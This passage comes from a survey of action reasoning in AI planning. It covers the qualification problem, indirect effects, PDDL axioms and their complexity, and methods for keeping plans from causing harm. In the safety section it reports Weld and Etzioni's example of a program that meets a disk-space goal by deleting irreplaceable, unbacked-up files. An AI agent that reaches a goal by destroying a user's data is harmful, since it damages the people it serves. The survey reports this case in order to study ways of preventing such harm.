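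Sorting the constraints correctly still doesn't give them a causal direction. McIlraith shows that under Lin and Reiter's method, which minimises change, turning on the pump has three possible outcomes: water enters the header, the pump breaks, or the power supply breaks. Each satisfies the ramification constraint.

Ginsberg and Smith ask the modeller to specify, for each action, which constraints can block it. The program computes the action's result without those constraints, then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the action is impossible. A modeller could therefore specify that a blocked exhaust prevents a car from starting but not a shuttle from launching.

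This order of work also avoids a growing list of exceptions. Suppose the modeller instead writes a rule that a block can't move to an occupied place. The rule fails if a rod connects the block to the one occupying that place, because the second block moves out of the way as the first arrives. The modeller can add an exception for connected blocks, but this fails if a third block stands where the second would go. Ginsberg and Smith's procedure first moves both connected blocks and then checks whether two blocks are in the same place, so it finds a collision only when the third block is there. A program that instead recorded every blocked move for 100 separate blocks would have to store 9,900 of them, because each block has 99 occupied places it can't move to.

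### Presuming that nothing is in the way

Constraints don't help with obstacles that nobody has thought of. For these, McCarthy proposed an abnormality predicate like the one he used for inertia. Let Ab(a, s) mean that something unusual prevents action a in situation s. A simple model of the car might contain

Poss(start, s) ↔ haskey(s) ∧ ¬Ab(start, s)

potato(s) → Ab(start, s)

Circumscribing Ab lets the program conclude that a driver who has the key can start the car, and withdraw that conclusion if it is told about the potato. The second formula uses "if" rather than "if and only if", so it allows for obstacles the modeller never listed. If the car doesn't start and there is no potato, the program can infer that something else is wrong. With Reiter's complete list of preconditions, the same observation would contradict the axioms.

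Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, reject treating failure as one possible outcome of an uncertain action, because the program could then no longer conclude that the action normally succeeds. Varzinczak does not assume a general solution to the qualification problem, because researchers widely regard it as difficult. He instead lets the modeller state the conditions under which particular actions are executable.

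### The potato that wouldn't go in

In 1987, Lifschitz discovered that minimising obstacles leads to anomalous models. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) gives a version in which someone puts a potato into the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Something unusual could prevent either action, such as the potato being too heavy to lift. Since there is no evidence of this, the program should predict that the potato goes in and the engine doesn't start, but there are two minimal models.

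| | Intended model | Anomalous model |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the potato in | succeeds | is impossible, for no known reason |
| Tailpipe afterwards | clogged | clear |
| Starting the engine | is impossible | is possible |
| Abnormality | the engine can't start | the potato can't go in |

As in the Yale shooting problem, neither model is smaller, and an unexplained event early in the story prevents an expected one later.

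The fault can leave a robot unable to plan anything. In Thielscher's later example, a robot can move a block or glue it to the table. It should predict that it can't move the block after gluing it. But that later obstacle can be absent from a minimal model in which the block is already immovable, the gripper is broken or the glue is unusable. Thielscher notes that no single action is possible in every minimal model, so the robot can't rely on any action.

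His remedy is to presume that an obstacle is absent only when nothing causes it. He treats each obstacle as a fluent that is false at the start by default and then persists by inertia, changing only if an action or some outside event causes it to. By default, no such outside event occurs. Gluing the block causes it to be stuck, which causes it to be immovable. The program derives this obstacle as an ordinary indirect effect and does not minimise it, so assuming that an earlier action mysteriously failed no longer avoids an abnormality.

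Thielscher proved that his defaults then lead to a single set of conclusions for this example. The robot can move the block at the start and can glue it, but can't move it afterwards. If the robot moves other blocks for a while and then returns to the glued one, the program still predicts that the block won't move.

Preferring late abnormalities would also give the right answer about the potato, but Thielscher objects that this approach can't handle actions with uncertain results. In his example, glue that the robot exposes to the air may or may not dry out. Drying would have a cause, so his program doesn't rule it out by default, and the robot can rely on fresh glue but not on glue it has left exposed.

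When an action fails unexpectedly, the same theory yields explanations. If the robot can't move a block that looks free, the theory implies that either the block is immovable or the gripper isn't working. A modeller who knows that the blocks are well made can rank the defaults so that a faulty gripper is the preferred explanation. An action may also fail when none of the obstacles in the model is present. Thielscher calls such failures "miraculous", and his 1996 theory allows one only if no known kind of obstacle could explain it.

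### Actions that happen but don't work

The robot can't move a block that is glued to the table. It can lift a slippery block, but the block falls back onto the table during the move. Thielscher calls the glue a strong qualification and the slipperiness a weak one. In his axioms, strong qualifications appear in the conditions for Poss, and weak ones appear in the conditions for an action's effects.

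Whether a law forbids an action or changes its effect affects what the program can predict. Suppose the robot lifts block A off block B to put it on block C. By default, the program concludes that A will end up on C. If the robot then sees that A isn't there, the program infers that A was not transportable and is now on the table. Had the modeller instead used a precondition to forbid moving slippery blocks like A, the action would have been impossible, and the program could not have predicted that A leaves B.

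One shot can have several effects, and an obstacle may prevent only some of them. In an example from Vo and Foo, shooting someone who wears a bulletproof jacket still makes a loud noise and empties the gun. They therefore give each effect its own assumption of normality, so the program can drop the prediction of death and keep the others. They criticise Thielscher for attaching obstacles to whole actions. The criticism is only partly fair, because his treatment of the slippery block attaches the obstacle to an effect.

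Some failures don't recur. If a robot drops an ordinary block by accident, it makes sense to try again. Thielscher adds a default that accidents don't happen, and ranks explanations so that a slippery block is less plausible than one accident but more plausible than two accidents with the same block. After the robot drops a block once, the program predicts that the next attempt will succeed. If the robot drops it again, the program infers that the block is not transportable.

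Attempting an impossible action can also have consequences. Vo and Foo discuss a case in which a passenger puts a gun in his pocket at home and goes to the airport with a valid ticket. A ramification constraint implies that the gun travels with him, and a qualification constraint implies that he can't board the plane. But when he tries to board, he is arrested. A model that contains only the action of boarding can't predict the arrest, because boarding is impossible. A modeller could instead describe an attempt to board, which is always possible and whose effects depend on whether the passenger has a gun.

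### What each mistake does to a plan

If a law that should forbid an action adds an effect instead, a planner can rely on changes that won't happen. Suppose the goal is for the second block not to be yellow, and the modeller has written the decree as a ramification constraint. The planner can then propose painting the first block yellow, predicting that the second will stop being yellow although nobody touches it. If the exhaust constraint is treated the same way, the planner could propose starting the car to clear the tailpipe.

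The opposite mistake, forbidding an action that can happen, hides the action's effects. Suppose a modeller who is thinking of cars makes it impossible to launch a shuttle with an object in its exhaust nozzle. A program then checks whether any sequence of actions could injure a person standing behind the nozzle. Because the model rules out this launch, the program reports that the object cannot hit the person, even though a real launch could blow it into them.

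The emperor's decree raises the same difficulty, because paint sticks to a second block whether or not the emperor permits it. McCain and Turner's law is correct if nobody ever disobeys, but a model that includes it cannot predict a violation. If the painter might disobey, the model should allow both blocks to be yellow, and the decree should be a rule that plans must satisfy.

People usually notice an invented effect as soon as they carry out the plan, because the second block is still yellow. A wrongly forbidden action can go unnoticed for much longer, since the planner never proposes it and so its user never sees it succeed. Ginsberg and Smith suggest treating a blocked action as a sign that the program may need a more detailed model. Their constraint on blocks describes only which arrangements are possible at one moment, so it does not determine what happens if the robot pushes anyway.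 A model of forces and accelerations could show whether the moving block stops, displaces the other one or damages it.

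## How do planners compute indirect effects, and at what cost?

A planner may consider thousands of actions before it finds a plan, and it needs the indirect effects of each one. A separate program can work these out in advance and write them into the action descriptions. Alternatively, the planner can derive them after each action, or a logic solver can find the plan and its effects together.

### Compiling the laws before planning

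Lin wrote a program that takes preconditions, direct effects and causal laws, and produces successor state axioms and STRIPS-like actions. Existing planners can use these actions even if they don't support causal laws.

Suppose there are three blocks, and stack(1, 2) moves block 1 from the table onto block 2. The action requires that block 1 is on the table and that both blocks are clear, which means that nothing is on top of them. The modeller writes only one direct effect, on(1, 2). Causal laws supply the rest, including

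on(x, y) ⇒ ¬ontable(x)

For each fluent F, the program writes an equation for its value after the action, succ(F), in terms of values before the action, such as init(F). Three of the equations for stack(1, 2), without the impossible cases in which a block is on itself, are

succ(on(1, 2)) ↔ true

succ(ontable(1)) ↔ init(ontable(1)) ∧ ¬(succ(on(1, 2)) ∨ succ(on(1, 3)))

succ(clear(2)) ↔ ¬succ(on(1, 2)) ∧ ¬succ(on(3, 2))

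The last two are not yet successor state axioms, because their right sides mention the new state. The program therefore solves the equations simultaneously. Substituting the first into the others makes both right sides false. The add list is then on(1, 2), and the delete list is ontable(1) and clear(2). The program leaves on(1, 3) off the delete list because the precondition implies that it was already false.

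A small change to a precondition can change many effects. In a version with a robot hand, pickup(1) requires block 1 to be on the table. If the modeller drops this requirement, the robot can also take block 1 off another block. The program then adds on(1, 2) and on(1, 3) to the delete list and computes when the block underneath becomes clear.

Lin's program compiled the 18 actions of the robot-hand version in half a second on a 1 GHz computer. It took eight seconds for the 27 actions of a domain in which a monkey fetches bananas. It spent about 90 percent of that time on effects that depend on the state, such as the banana moving with the monkey if the monkey is holding it. The hand-written version of this domain in Drew McDermott's collection of planning problems omits this effect. If the banana starts at location 1 and the goal is to have it at location 2, a planner using that version will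 find no plan.

The method needs a finite list of objects, because the program makes a separate copy of each law and action for every combination of objects. Lin proved that for two restricted classes of domain, results for a few objects also hold for larger numbers. The step that handles state-dependent effects is coNP-hard, so it probably has no algorithm that is fast in every case. The modeller must supply complete preconditions, since the program does not derive implicit ones. Laws that form a cycle can leave an effect undetermined. For example, given the law p ⇒ p, a fluent p that was false before an action may be true or false after it.

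### Deriving facts after every action

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for describing planning problems. It divides predicates into basic ones, which actions change directly, and derived ones, whose values follow from the basic ones through rules called axioms. In a power network, for example, the positions of the switches are basic and the set of lines with power is derived. A simplified axiom is

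fed(x) ← source(x) ∨ ∃y (fed(y) ∧ closed(x, y))

where closed(x, y) means that a closed switch connects x and y. After every action, the planner sets all derived facts to false and applies the axioms repeatedly until they yield nothing new. If a source connects to line A, A to B and B to C, the planner derives that A has power, then B, then C. After someone opens the switch between A and B, it derives only that A has power.

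Lines B and C are still connected to each other, but the planner starts with both false, so neither can justify the other, just as the meshed gears could not start each other.

Negation requires more care. Suppose a second axiom states that a line is dark if it is not fed:

dark(x) ← ¬fed(x)

If the planner applied this axiom too early, it would conclude that C is dark before it had derived that C has power. It must finish computing "fed" first. Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel (2005), in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms*, therefore require the axioms to be stratified. This means that one can sort the derived predicates into numbered layers so that, for every axiom defining a predicate in layer i,

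- each derived predicate in its condition belongs to layer i or lower, and
- each derived predicate that appears negated there belongs to a layer lower than i.

The planner completes each layer of axioms before starting the next. A set of axioms may allow several layerings, but they all give the same result, and a program can find one in polynomial time. If one axiom makes p true when q is false, and another makes q true when p is false, the two axioms have no layering.

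PDDL axioms are weaker than the causal laws of McCain and Turner or of Lin, because an action cannot directly change a derived predicate and a derived fact cannot persist by inertia. The lamp can be derived from its two switches. But in Thielscher's relay circuit, both a person and the relay can open the second switch, so the switch fits neither the basic nor the derived category. A light detector that stays on after a flash has to be basic, so the modeller must write its changes into the actions. Thiébaux and colleagues call the strict division between basic and derived predicates "a bit restrictive", but they think it is usually sufficient for the problems that interest planning researchers.

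### Why axioms are hard to remove

Since many planners do not support axioms, some researchers proposed translating them into ordinary actions. Thiébaux and colleagues proved that no such translation is likely to be compact in general. Their result concerns two classes of problem: EXPTIME, which programs can solve in exponential time, and PSPACE, which programs can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that EXPTIME is larger, though nobody has proved it. Unless the two are equal, no translation of PDDL with axioms into PDDL without them can guarantee both that

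- the domain description grows at most polynomially, and
- the shortest plans grow at most polynomially.

This holds even if the translator has unlimited time and the axioms contain no negation.

The proof compares two questions. With axioms, deciding whether a single action can achieve the goal is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. The difficulty comes from evaluating the axioms, which can encode a very long computation. Without axioms, deciding whether there is a plan of polynomial length is only PSPACE-complete. A compact translation would turn the first question into the second, so polynomial memory would be enough for every problem in EXPTIME. (Because the translator may take unlimited time, the last step also relies on a theorem by Karp and Lipton.)

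The result depends on recursion, as in the axiom for "fed", which refers to itself. Axioms without recursion can make a description shorter, but a translator can remove them in polynomial time without lengthening the plans. However, *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) notes that simply replacing each derived predicate with its definition can make the description exponentially larger.

The result also depends on the axioms containing variables. If the modeller first replaces each axiom with copies for particular objects, a translation exists that lengthens plans only polynomially. However, the number of derived facts can grow exponentially with the number of arguments a predicate takes.

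### What compilation costs in practice

Thiébaux and colleagues also wrote a translation that keeps the domain description small. For each layer of axioms, it adds one action that applies all the axioms in that layer once and another that checks whether this yielded anything new. The planner must insert these bookkeeping actions between the real ones, so plans can become exponentially longer in the worst case.

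One experiment measured this cost by comparing a version of the planner FF that was extended to evaluate axioms directly with the original FF, which ran on the translated problems. In one test, the planner had to restore power in a network after a fault by opening and closing switches until the healthy lines had power again, without reconnecting the faulty ones.

| Network | Lines | Time with axioms | Time after translation | Actions with axioms | Actions after translation |
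|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 5 | 0.02 s | 0.08 s | 5 | 36 |
| random | 9 | 0.20 s | 1.65 s | 7 | 61 |
| simplified rural | 11 | 0.68 s | 7.81 s | 6 | 44 |
| rural | 26 | 9.67 s | 469.11 s | 6 | 76 |

On the rural network the translated problem took almost 50 times as long, although most of its 76 actions are bookkeeping. In the blocks world, direct evaluation was clearly faster in five of six test series. It was also faster at finding errors in communication protocols, where the axioms are not recursive and the translation lengthens plans only slightly. Thiébaux and colleagues attribute the difference to the translation giving the planner more actions to choose from at each step, making plans longer, and making estimates of the remaining distance to the goal less informative.

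The 2004 International Planning Competition gave similar results. Several planners solved every power network problem in the version with axioms. When the designers of one of these planners ran it on the translated version, it solved only some of the smallest problems. *Marvin* (2011), which describes one of the competing planners, reports that the size of the translated files limited which problems the organisers could offer in that form. Thiébaux and colleagues also tried to translate the power network into pure STRIPS, without conditional effects. They tested about 20 combinations of translations, and each produced either files too large to store or plans too long for any planner to find.

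### What current planners support

According to *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022), modern planning techniques rarely support axioms directly, especially when the planner has to find the lowest-cost plan. The main obstacle is the heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. A planner that guarantees the lowest-cost plan normally uses an admissible heuristic, which never overestimates the remaining cost. The informative admissible heuristics in Fast Downward, a widely used planning system, do not support derived predicates, according to *Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025).

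Fast Downward has heuristics for finding plans that may not be optimal. These treat axioms as optional actions, which works poorly when a derived predicate has to be false. The standard version adds derived predicates that represent the negated ones, but there can be very many of these. A version that needs less computation assumes that any derived predicate can become false without any action. If the goal is to keep a line dark, its estimate leaves out the actions needed to disconnect the line.

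Grundke and Röger (2025), in *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)*, found a further limitation in how Fast Downward prepares axioms. In their example, a two-player game, a position is winning if the player can make a move after which every reply leads to another winning position. Fast Downward replaces "every reply leads to a winning position" with "no reply leads to a position that is not winning". The definition of "winning" then depends on its own negation, so the axioms cannot be layered, although the original axiom was acceptable. For a fixed set of positions, a program could avoid this by listing every reply, but the description would be longer.

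Thiébaux and colleagues used a similar rewriting step in 2005. Grundke and Röger show that the step is invalid in general but the main result about translation still holds. They also prove that the official PDDL standard, which allows only basic predicates to be negated in axioms, can express exactly as much as stratified axioms.

Researchers still use many of the same test problems. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) includes the power network and the communication protocols, where axioms define deadlocks. It also includes the puzzle game Sokoban, where axioms determine which squares the player can reach. The paper's post-processing method does not work on domains with stratified axioms.

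### Giving the whole theory to a solver

The Causal Calculator, a program from the University of Texas at Austin, searches for plans using a satisfiability solver, which looks for truth values that make a propositional formula true. The program makes a copy of the causal theory for each time step, translates the copies into a formula by completion, and adds the starting state and the goal. The true action variables in any solution form a candidate plan. For the lamp circuit, a ten-step plan needs 53 variables: three fluents at 11 moments and two possible actions at each of ten steps.

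Answer set planning works similarly, but the modeller writes rules instead of formulas. For the second switch, inertia takes two rules:

sw2(t+1) ← sw2(t), not ¬sw2(t+1)

¬sw2(t+1) ← ¬sw2(t), not sw2(t+1)

Here ¬sw2 means that the switch is open, while "not" is negation as failure, so the rules work like Reiter's frame default. The law that lights the lamp is

light(t) ← sw1(t), sw2(t)

Other rules turn the lamp off when either switch is open, specify the direct effects of toggling, and let the solver choose which actions occur. A final constraint rejects any solution in which the goal is false at the last step. If the first switch is open and the second closed, the solver can choose toggle1(0) to light the lamp.

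Like the hybrid event calculus programs, a planner of this kind tries successive plan lengths and cannot rule out a plan longer than its limit. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with 20 true-or-false fluents it has at most 1,048,575 actions, but this bound is far too high to be useful.

Every step adds another copy of the variables, so short plans are especially useful here. *Axioms in Model-based Planners* (2017) added PDDL axioms to ASPlan and IPlan, two planners that rely on general-purpose solvers. Problems written with axioms tended to need fewer steps than versions without them, and the planners solved more of the problems when they were written with axioms.

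### When the starting state is partly unknown

Evaluating stratified axioms without variables takes only polynomial time per state, so adding indirect effects of this kind leaves the planning problem in the same complexity class. Missing knowledge affects complexity more. The table covers planning with deterministic actions, where the planner cannot observe anything while it carries out the plan.

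| Plan length | Starting state known | Starting state partly unknown |
|---|---|---|
| at most polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| unlimited | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

In the NP-complete case, a program can quickly check a proposed plan by following it from the starting state. If the initial values of k fluents are unknown, there may be 2ᵏ possible starting states, and the plan has to work from all of them. This extra check raises the problem's complexity to Σ₂ᵖ. Causal laws that allow several outcomes cause the same difficulty, because the plan has to work for every outcome.

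A planner can represent missing knowledge as a belief state, the set of states the world might be in. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues define the belief state after an action as the set of states that the action could produce from any state in the previous belief state. If the first switch is open, the lamp is off and the position of the second switch is unknown, the belief state has two members. Closing the first switch lights the lamp in one and leaves it off in the other.

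The basic solver encoding gives a misleading answer here. If the modeller leaves sw2(0) unspecified, the solver can pick whichever value helps it reach the goal. It can set the second switch to closed and return a plan that only closes the first. That plan fails if the second switch is actually open at the start. No fixed sequence of actions is certain to light the lamp, because toggling the second switch changes its position in both possible states, so it is always closed in one and open in the other.

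A plan that includes an observation can succeed. Someone closes the first switch and looks at the lamp. If the lamp is dark, the wiring implies that the second switch is open, and closing it turns on the lamp.

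## Does an accurate action model keep plans from doing harm?

An accurate action model lets a planner predict harm, such as a lamp waking a sleeping child, but gives it no reason to avoid that harm. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, point out that a planner without preferences may treat all plans that reach the goal as equally good, apart from the cost of their actions. Costs can even favour the harmful plan, as when a robot's shortest route to the kitchen knocks over a vase and going round it takes more steps.

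A modeller can list and forbid the changes they know would be harmful. To avoid harms that nobody has listed, the planner needs a more general standard, such as changing as little as possible or leaving other people able to do what they could do before.

### Conditions that no action may disturb

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a program whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 percent. The program succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni turn part of this rule into two kinds of condition on plans, "dont-disturb" and "restore".

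The condition dont-disturb(C) forbids every action in the plan from making C false. To protect the documents, the user could write

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

which means that every file f must either have a copy on tape or still exist. Let W₀ be the description of the starting state and Wⱼ the description after the plan's jth action. The plan satisfies the condition if, for every j and every choice of objects for the variables in C,

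if W₀ entails C, then Wⱼ entails C

An agent therefore doesn't have to repair violations that already exist. If C requires that nobody else can read a user's files, and others can already read one of the files at the start, the agent may leave it that way. This exemption also keeps the conditions from contradicting each other, since a plan that does nothing satisfies all of them.

Before adding an action to its plan, the planner computes when each of the action's effects would violate a condition. If the condition protects P ∨ Q and an effect makes P false, the effect violates the condition exactly when Q is also false. Deleting paper.tex is therefore a violation if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner can respond in four ways.

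| Response | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| disavow | adds the action anyway, because the effect was already true at the start |
| confront | makes sure that the effect won't occur, if it depends on a condition that can be made false |
| evade | makes sure that C will still be true after the action for another reason |
| refuse | looks for a different action |

The planner can't disavow the deletion, because the file exists at the start. It can't confront the deletion either, because deleting a file always removes it. It can evade the violation by first copying the file to tape, or refuse to delete the file.

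Confrontation works in the lamp circuit. Suppose the second switch is closed, the lamp is off and a child is asleep in the room. The goal is to close the first switch, and the user adds the constraint dont-disturb(¬light). Closing the first switch lights the lamp only if the second is closed, so the planner opens the second switch before closing the first, and the lamp stays off.

The planner finds this plan only if the description of toggle1 includes the effect on the lamp. Weld and Etzioni exclude general laws about the domain, so the modeller has to write every indirect effect into each action that produces it. If the modeller mentions only the switch, the test finds no violation and the resulting plan wakes the child. A program like Lin's can use causal laws to complete the action descriptions. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows the whole starting state, that nothing else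 changes the world and that every action has a single predictable outcome.

They chose this restricted kind of condition partly because it is quick to check. If an action has e effects and the condition contains c literals, the test takes time proportional to e × c. They also considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores states by how desirable they are, but the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case would have to examine every plan. Requiring a proof in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would also be intractable. Dont-disturb conditions sometimes speed up the search by ruling out actions, but they can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

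### Cleaning up afterwards

Some conditions need to hold only when the agent has finished. A program that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files, but it should compress them again. Weld and Etzioni write this as restore(compressed(f)). If G is the goal and Wₙ describes the final state, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every choice of objects,

if W₀ entails C, then Wₙ entails C or G entails ¬C

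Dont-disturb conditions take priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over restore conditions, so a goal that requires C to be false overrides a condition to restore C. An agent must refuse a request to free disk space if the only way to do so is to delete files without a backup. It should carry out a request even if the only way to do so leaves one file uncompressed.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal. It then adds a clean-up goal for each condition the plan's actions disturbed, and abandons any it can't achieve. Clean-up actions need the same checks, because wiping the counter may drop crumbs on the floor. In the lamp example, restore(sw2) would require closing the second switch again. This would light the lamp, so the planner abandons the clean-up goal and leaves the switch open.

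This procedure can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner picks the one whose mess nobody can clean up, it doesn't go back to try the other. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they attribute that to the reversibility of most actions in kitchens and computer systems. Breaking a vase is not reversible, so it calls for a dont-disturb condition.

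Weld and Etzioni also considered making the agent clean up after other people and keep them from harming themselves. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent that doesn't know what other people are trying to do might also put their things away while they are still working.

### Recognising that a harm is unavoidable

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar kind of condition. An avoid condition is a formula φ that must be false in every state from the start of the plan to the end. Unlike dont-disturb, it makes no exception for existing violations, so if φ is true at the start, no plan is acceptable.

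A planner can keep a condition φ from ever becoming true by discarding every state in which it holds. Alternatively, a program can change the planning problem beforehand to rule out φ, for instance by adding ¬φ to the goal and to the precondition of every action. Steinmetz and colleagues compared these methods with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per task.

| Method | Plans found (573 tasks) | Tasks proved unsolvable (290 tasks) |
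|---|---|---|
| add ¬φ to every precondition | 43 | 37 |
| translate φ from temporal logic | 93 | 40 |
| define φ with a PDDL axiom | 152 | 65 |
| discard states where φ is true | 271 | 83 |
| also discard states in learned traps | 279 | 139 |

Adding ¬φ to the preconditions worked worst because the planning system has to expand the formula separately for every action, and the expansion can be exponentially longer than φ.

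A trap, in the table's last row, is a set of states from which the planner can't reach the goal without making the avoid condition φ true. More exactly, φ is true in every goal state in the set, and every action that leads out of the set starts or ends in a state where φ is true. In a small example from the paper, the avoid condition is y, and the only way to achieve z is to achieve y first, then x. The starting state doesn't violate the condition, but every plan from there does. A planner that detects the trap can stop searching.

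Traps hardly increased the number of plans found, but they raised the number of tasks the planner proved unsolvable from 83 to 139. This matters for safety because a planner that proves there is no acceptable plan can report this instead of running until its time is up. But the size of the gain depends on the tasks. Steinmetz and colleagues built many of the unsolvable ones by forbidding combinations of roads until no permitted route was left. In three of their other domains, there was nothing to predict because the planner could avoid φ from every state where φ wasn't already true.

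Researchers continue to add explicit conditions of this kind to planners. *R-HTN* (2026) describes agents that check their current state and the states their plan will lead to against standing directives, such as keeping out of red zones. An agent that predicts a violation can change its plan to reach the goal without entering the zone. The paper contrasts these agents with "compliant" ones, which carry out the user's task and ignore the directives. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) instead extends PDDL problems with a "danger fluent", a number that tracks how many dangers a plan has triggered. This count can distinguish a plan that triggers one danger from one that triggers five, while a strict avoid condition rejects both.

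### Counting the changes nobody asked for

A planner can use these conditions only for harms that someone thought to list. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues therefore looked for ways to judge plans without such a list in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They suggest that, if nothing more is known, a cautious planner should leave the world as close as possible to how it was before.

They define a fluent side effect as a change in a fluent that the goal didn't ask for. In a STRIPS problem, let I be the set of fluents true at the start, G the set that the goal requires and s the set true at the end. Then

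- f is a fluent side effect if f is in s but in neither I nor G, and
- ¬f is a fluent side effect if f is in I but not in s.

A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with the fewest possible fluent side effects. An existing planner that minimises action costs can find one once a program has converted the side effects into costs. The program adds an action called "end", which requires the original goal and after which no ordinary action can occur. It also adds two bookkeeping actions for each fluent f outside the goal. The action ✓f requires f to have its initial value and costs 0, while ×f requires f to have changed and costs 1. The new goal requires the plan to include one of the two for every such fluent. Ordinary actions cost 0, so the plan with the lowest total cost has the fewest side effects, however many steps it takes.

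In the lamp circuit, when the second switch is closed and the lamp is off, the first switch can end up closed in two ways.

| Ordinary actions | Bookkeeping after "end" | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| toggle1 | ✓sw2, ×light | 1 |
| toggle2, toggle1 | ×sw2, ✓light | 1 |

Winslett's method left a tie between the same two outcomes, but only because it allowed the second switch to open by itself. Here the robot opens the second switch, so both plans would work as predicted. Their costs are equal only because they leave out the sleeping child. If the modeller raises the cost of ×light to 5, the planner selects the plan that opens the second switch.

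Using minimal change to predict an action's effects involves an assumption about how the world responds, and that assumption can be false. A planner that uses minimal change as an objective only ranks plans by the effects the model has already predicted, so the ranking can't correct a bad prediction. If the model wrongly implied that toggle1 leaves the lamp off, the planner would count no side effects for the plan that wakes the child.

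Even with correct predictions, the number of changed fluents is a crude measure of harm because it depends on how the modeller describes the world. Moving box B from b to a changes two fluents, AT(B, b) and AT(B, a), but breaking a vase may change only one. If the robot has to do one or the other, it breaks the vase under a fluent-preserving plan. Klassen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to changes such as a broken vase, but then someone must specify which changes matter, as with the listed conditions.

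The count also leaves out temporary changes, because it compares only the first state with the last. If a robot turns on the lamp, finds what it needs and turns the lamp off again, the lamp does not count as a side effect, though the light may have woken the child. The condition dont-disturb(¬light) would rule out this plan.

### Leaving others able to act

Whether a change is harmful often depends on whom it affects. If a robot is still holding a screwdriver when it finishes its work, this may be useful to the robot but bad for others who need the screwdriver. Klassen and colleagues therefore define two kinds of side effect by what other agents can do afterwards. They assume that one agent carries out its whole plan before another acts.

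A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could have reached some goal before the plan, but can't reach it afterwards by any sequence of its own actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state it covers, and a plan has a policy side effect if a policy that would have led the agent to a goal before the plan no longer does. If a goal becomes unreachable, every policy for reaching it fails, so a goal side effect implies policy side effects. The converse is false, because when one policy fails, the agent may still be able to reach the goal with different actions.

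To score a plan, the modeller supplies a set H of pairs (Ĝ, i), where Ĝ is a goal that agent i might have, and gives each pair a weight w(Ĝ, i). The score for goal side effects is the total weight of the pairs in H for which agent i can no longer reach Ĝ. A goal-preserving plan is one with the lowest score. If each weight is the probability that agent i acts next and wants Ĝ, this plan has the best chance of leaving the next agent's goal reachable. The weights can also represent how important it is to keep each goal reachable, even if nobody is likely to pursue it. The score for policy-preserving plans is similar but uses pairs of goals and policies.

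Klassen and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a robot truck that has to drive through a grid to a factory. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and no animal can enter an oily cell. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up at most three cells. If it drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three places. In a better plan, the truck cleans some cells on the way so the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, although the raccoon has to change its planned route.

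| Planning method | Fluent side effects | Policies blocked (of 3) | Goals blocked (of 3) | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| fluent-preserving | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| policy-preserving | not reported | 1 | 1 | 6.5 s |
| goal-preserving | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

The fluent-preserving plan changes four fewer fluents than the standard one, but it doesn't help any of the animals. Klassen and colleagues do not report how many goals the policy-preserving plan blocks, but the number in the table follows from their definitions. Blocking a goal also blocks the policy for it, so this plan blocks at most one goal, and the goal-preserving result shows that no plan blocks fewer than one.

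The planning times differ partly because some methods have to compute more than others. To find a policy-preserving plan, the program takes a plan that might be followed by each animal in turn, and uses regression to find the conditions under which the last few actions of that plan would still succeed. The truck's plan preserves that animal's policy if one of these conditions is true at the end.

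To produce a goal-preserving plan, the planner has to find the animals' routes itself. Once the truck has reached the factory, an action called "clone" copies the value of every fluent. The planner then looks for actions by which the beaver can reach the tree, resets the world to the copy, and does the same for the wood and the fountain. It may give up on a goal, for a penalty equal to the goal's weight. The planner thus has to solve the truck's problem and the animals' problems in one search. The times in the last row are not strictly comparable with the others, because this method needs conditional effects, which the planner used for the other three does not support.

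### More examples, and a case where fewer changes did more harm

Klassen and colleagues compared goal-preserving planning with standard planning on 12 problems, from the wildlife domain and three standard planning domains that they adapted. Goal-preserving planning left every listed goal reachable in all of them except the wildlife problem. But standard planning had blocked goals in only five problems, and three of these are versions of one storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. The method can find less obstructive plans, but these results are not evidence of how often ordinary plans obstruct other agents, especially since the researchers chose domains in which agents could interfere with each other.

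Changing fewer fluents sometimes also helped other agents. In the storage problem, where hoists move crates into depots, the fluent-preserving plan reduced fluent side effects from 14 to 10 and blocked goals from two to none. In the problem floortile-a, where robots paint patterns on floor tiles, fluent side effects fell from six to two, but blocked goals rose from none to one. Klassen and colleagues give no reason for the increase. One possible explanation is that a small change in the wrong place could cut another robot off from part of the floor, because the technical appendix to *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* includes the rule that no robot can stand on a painted tile.

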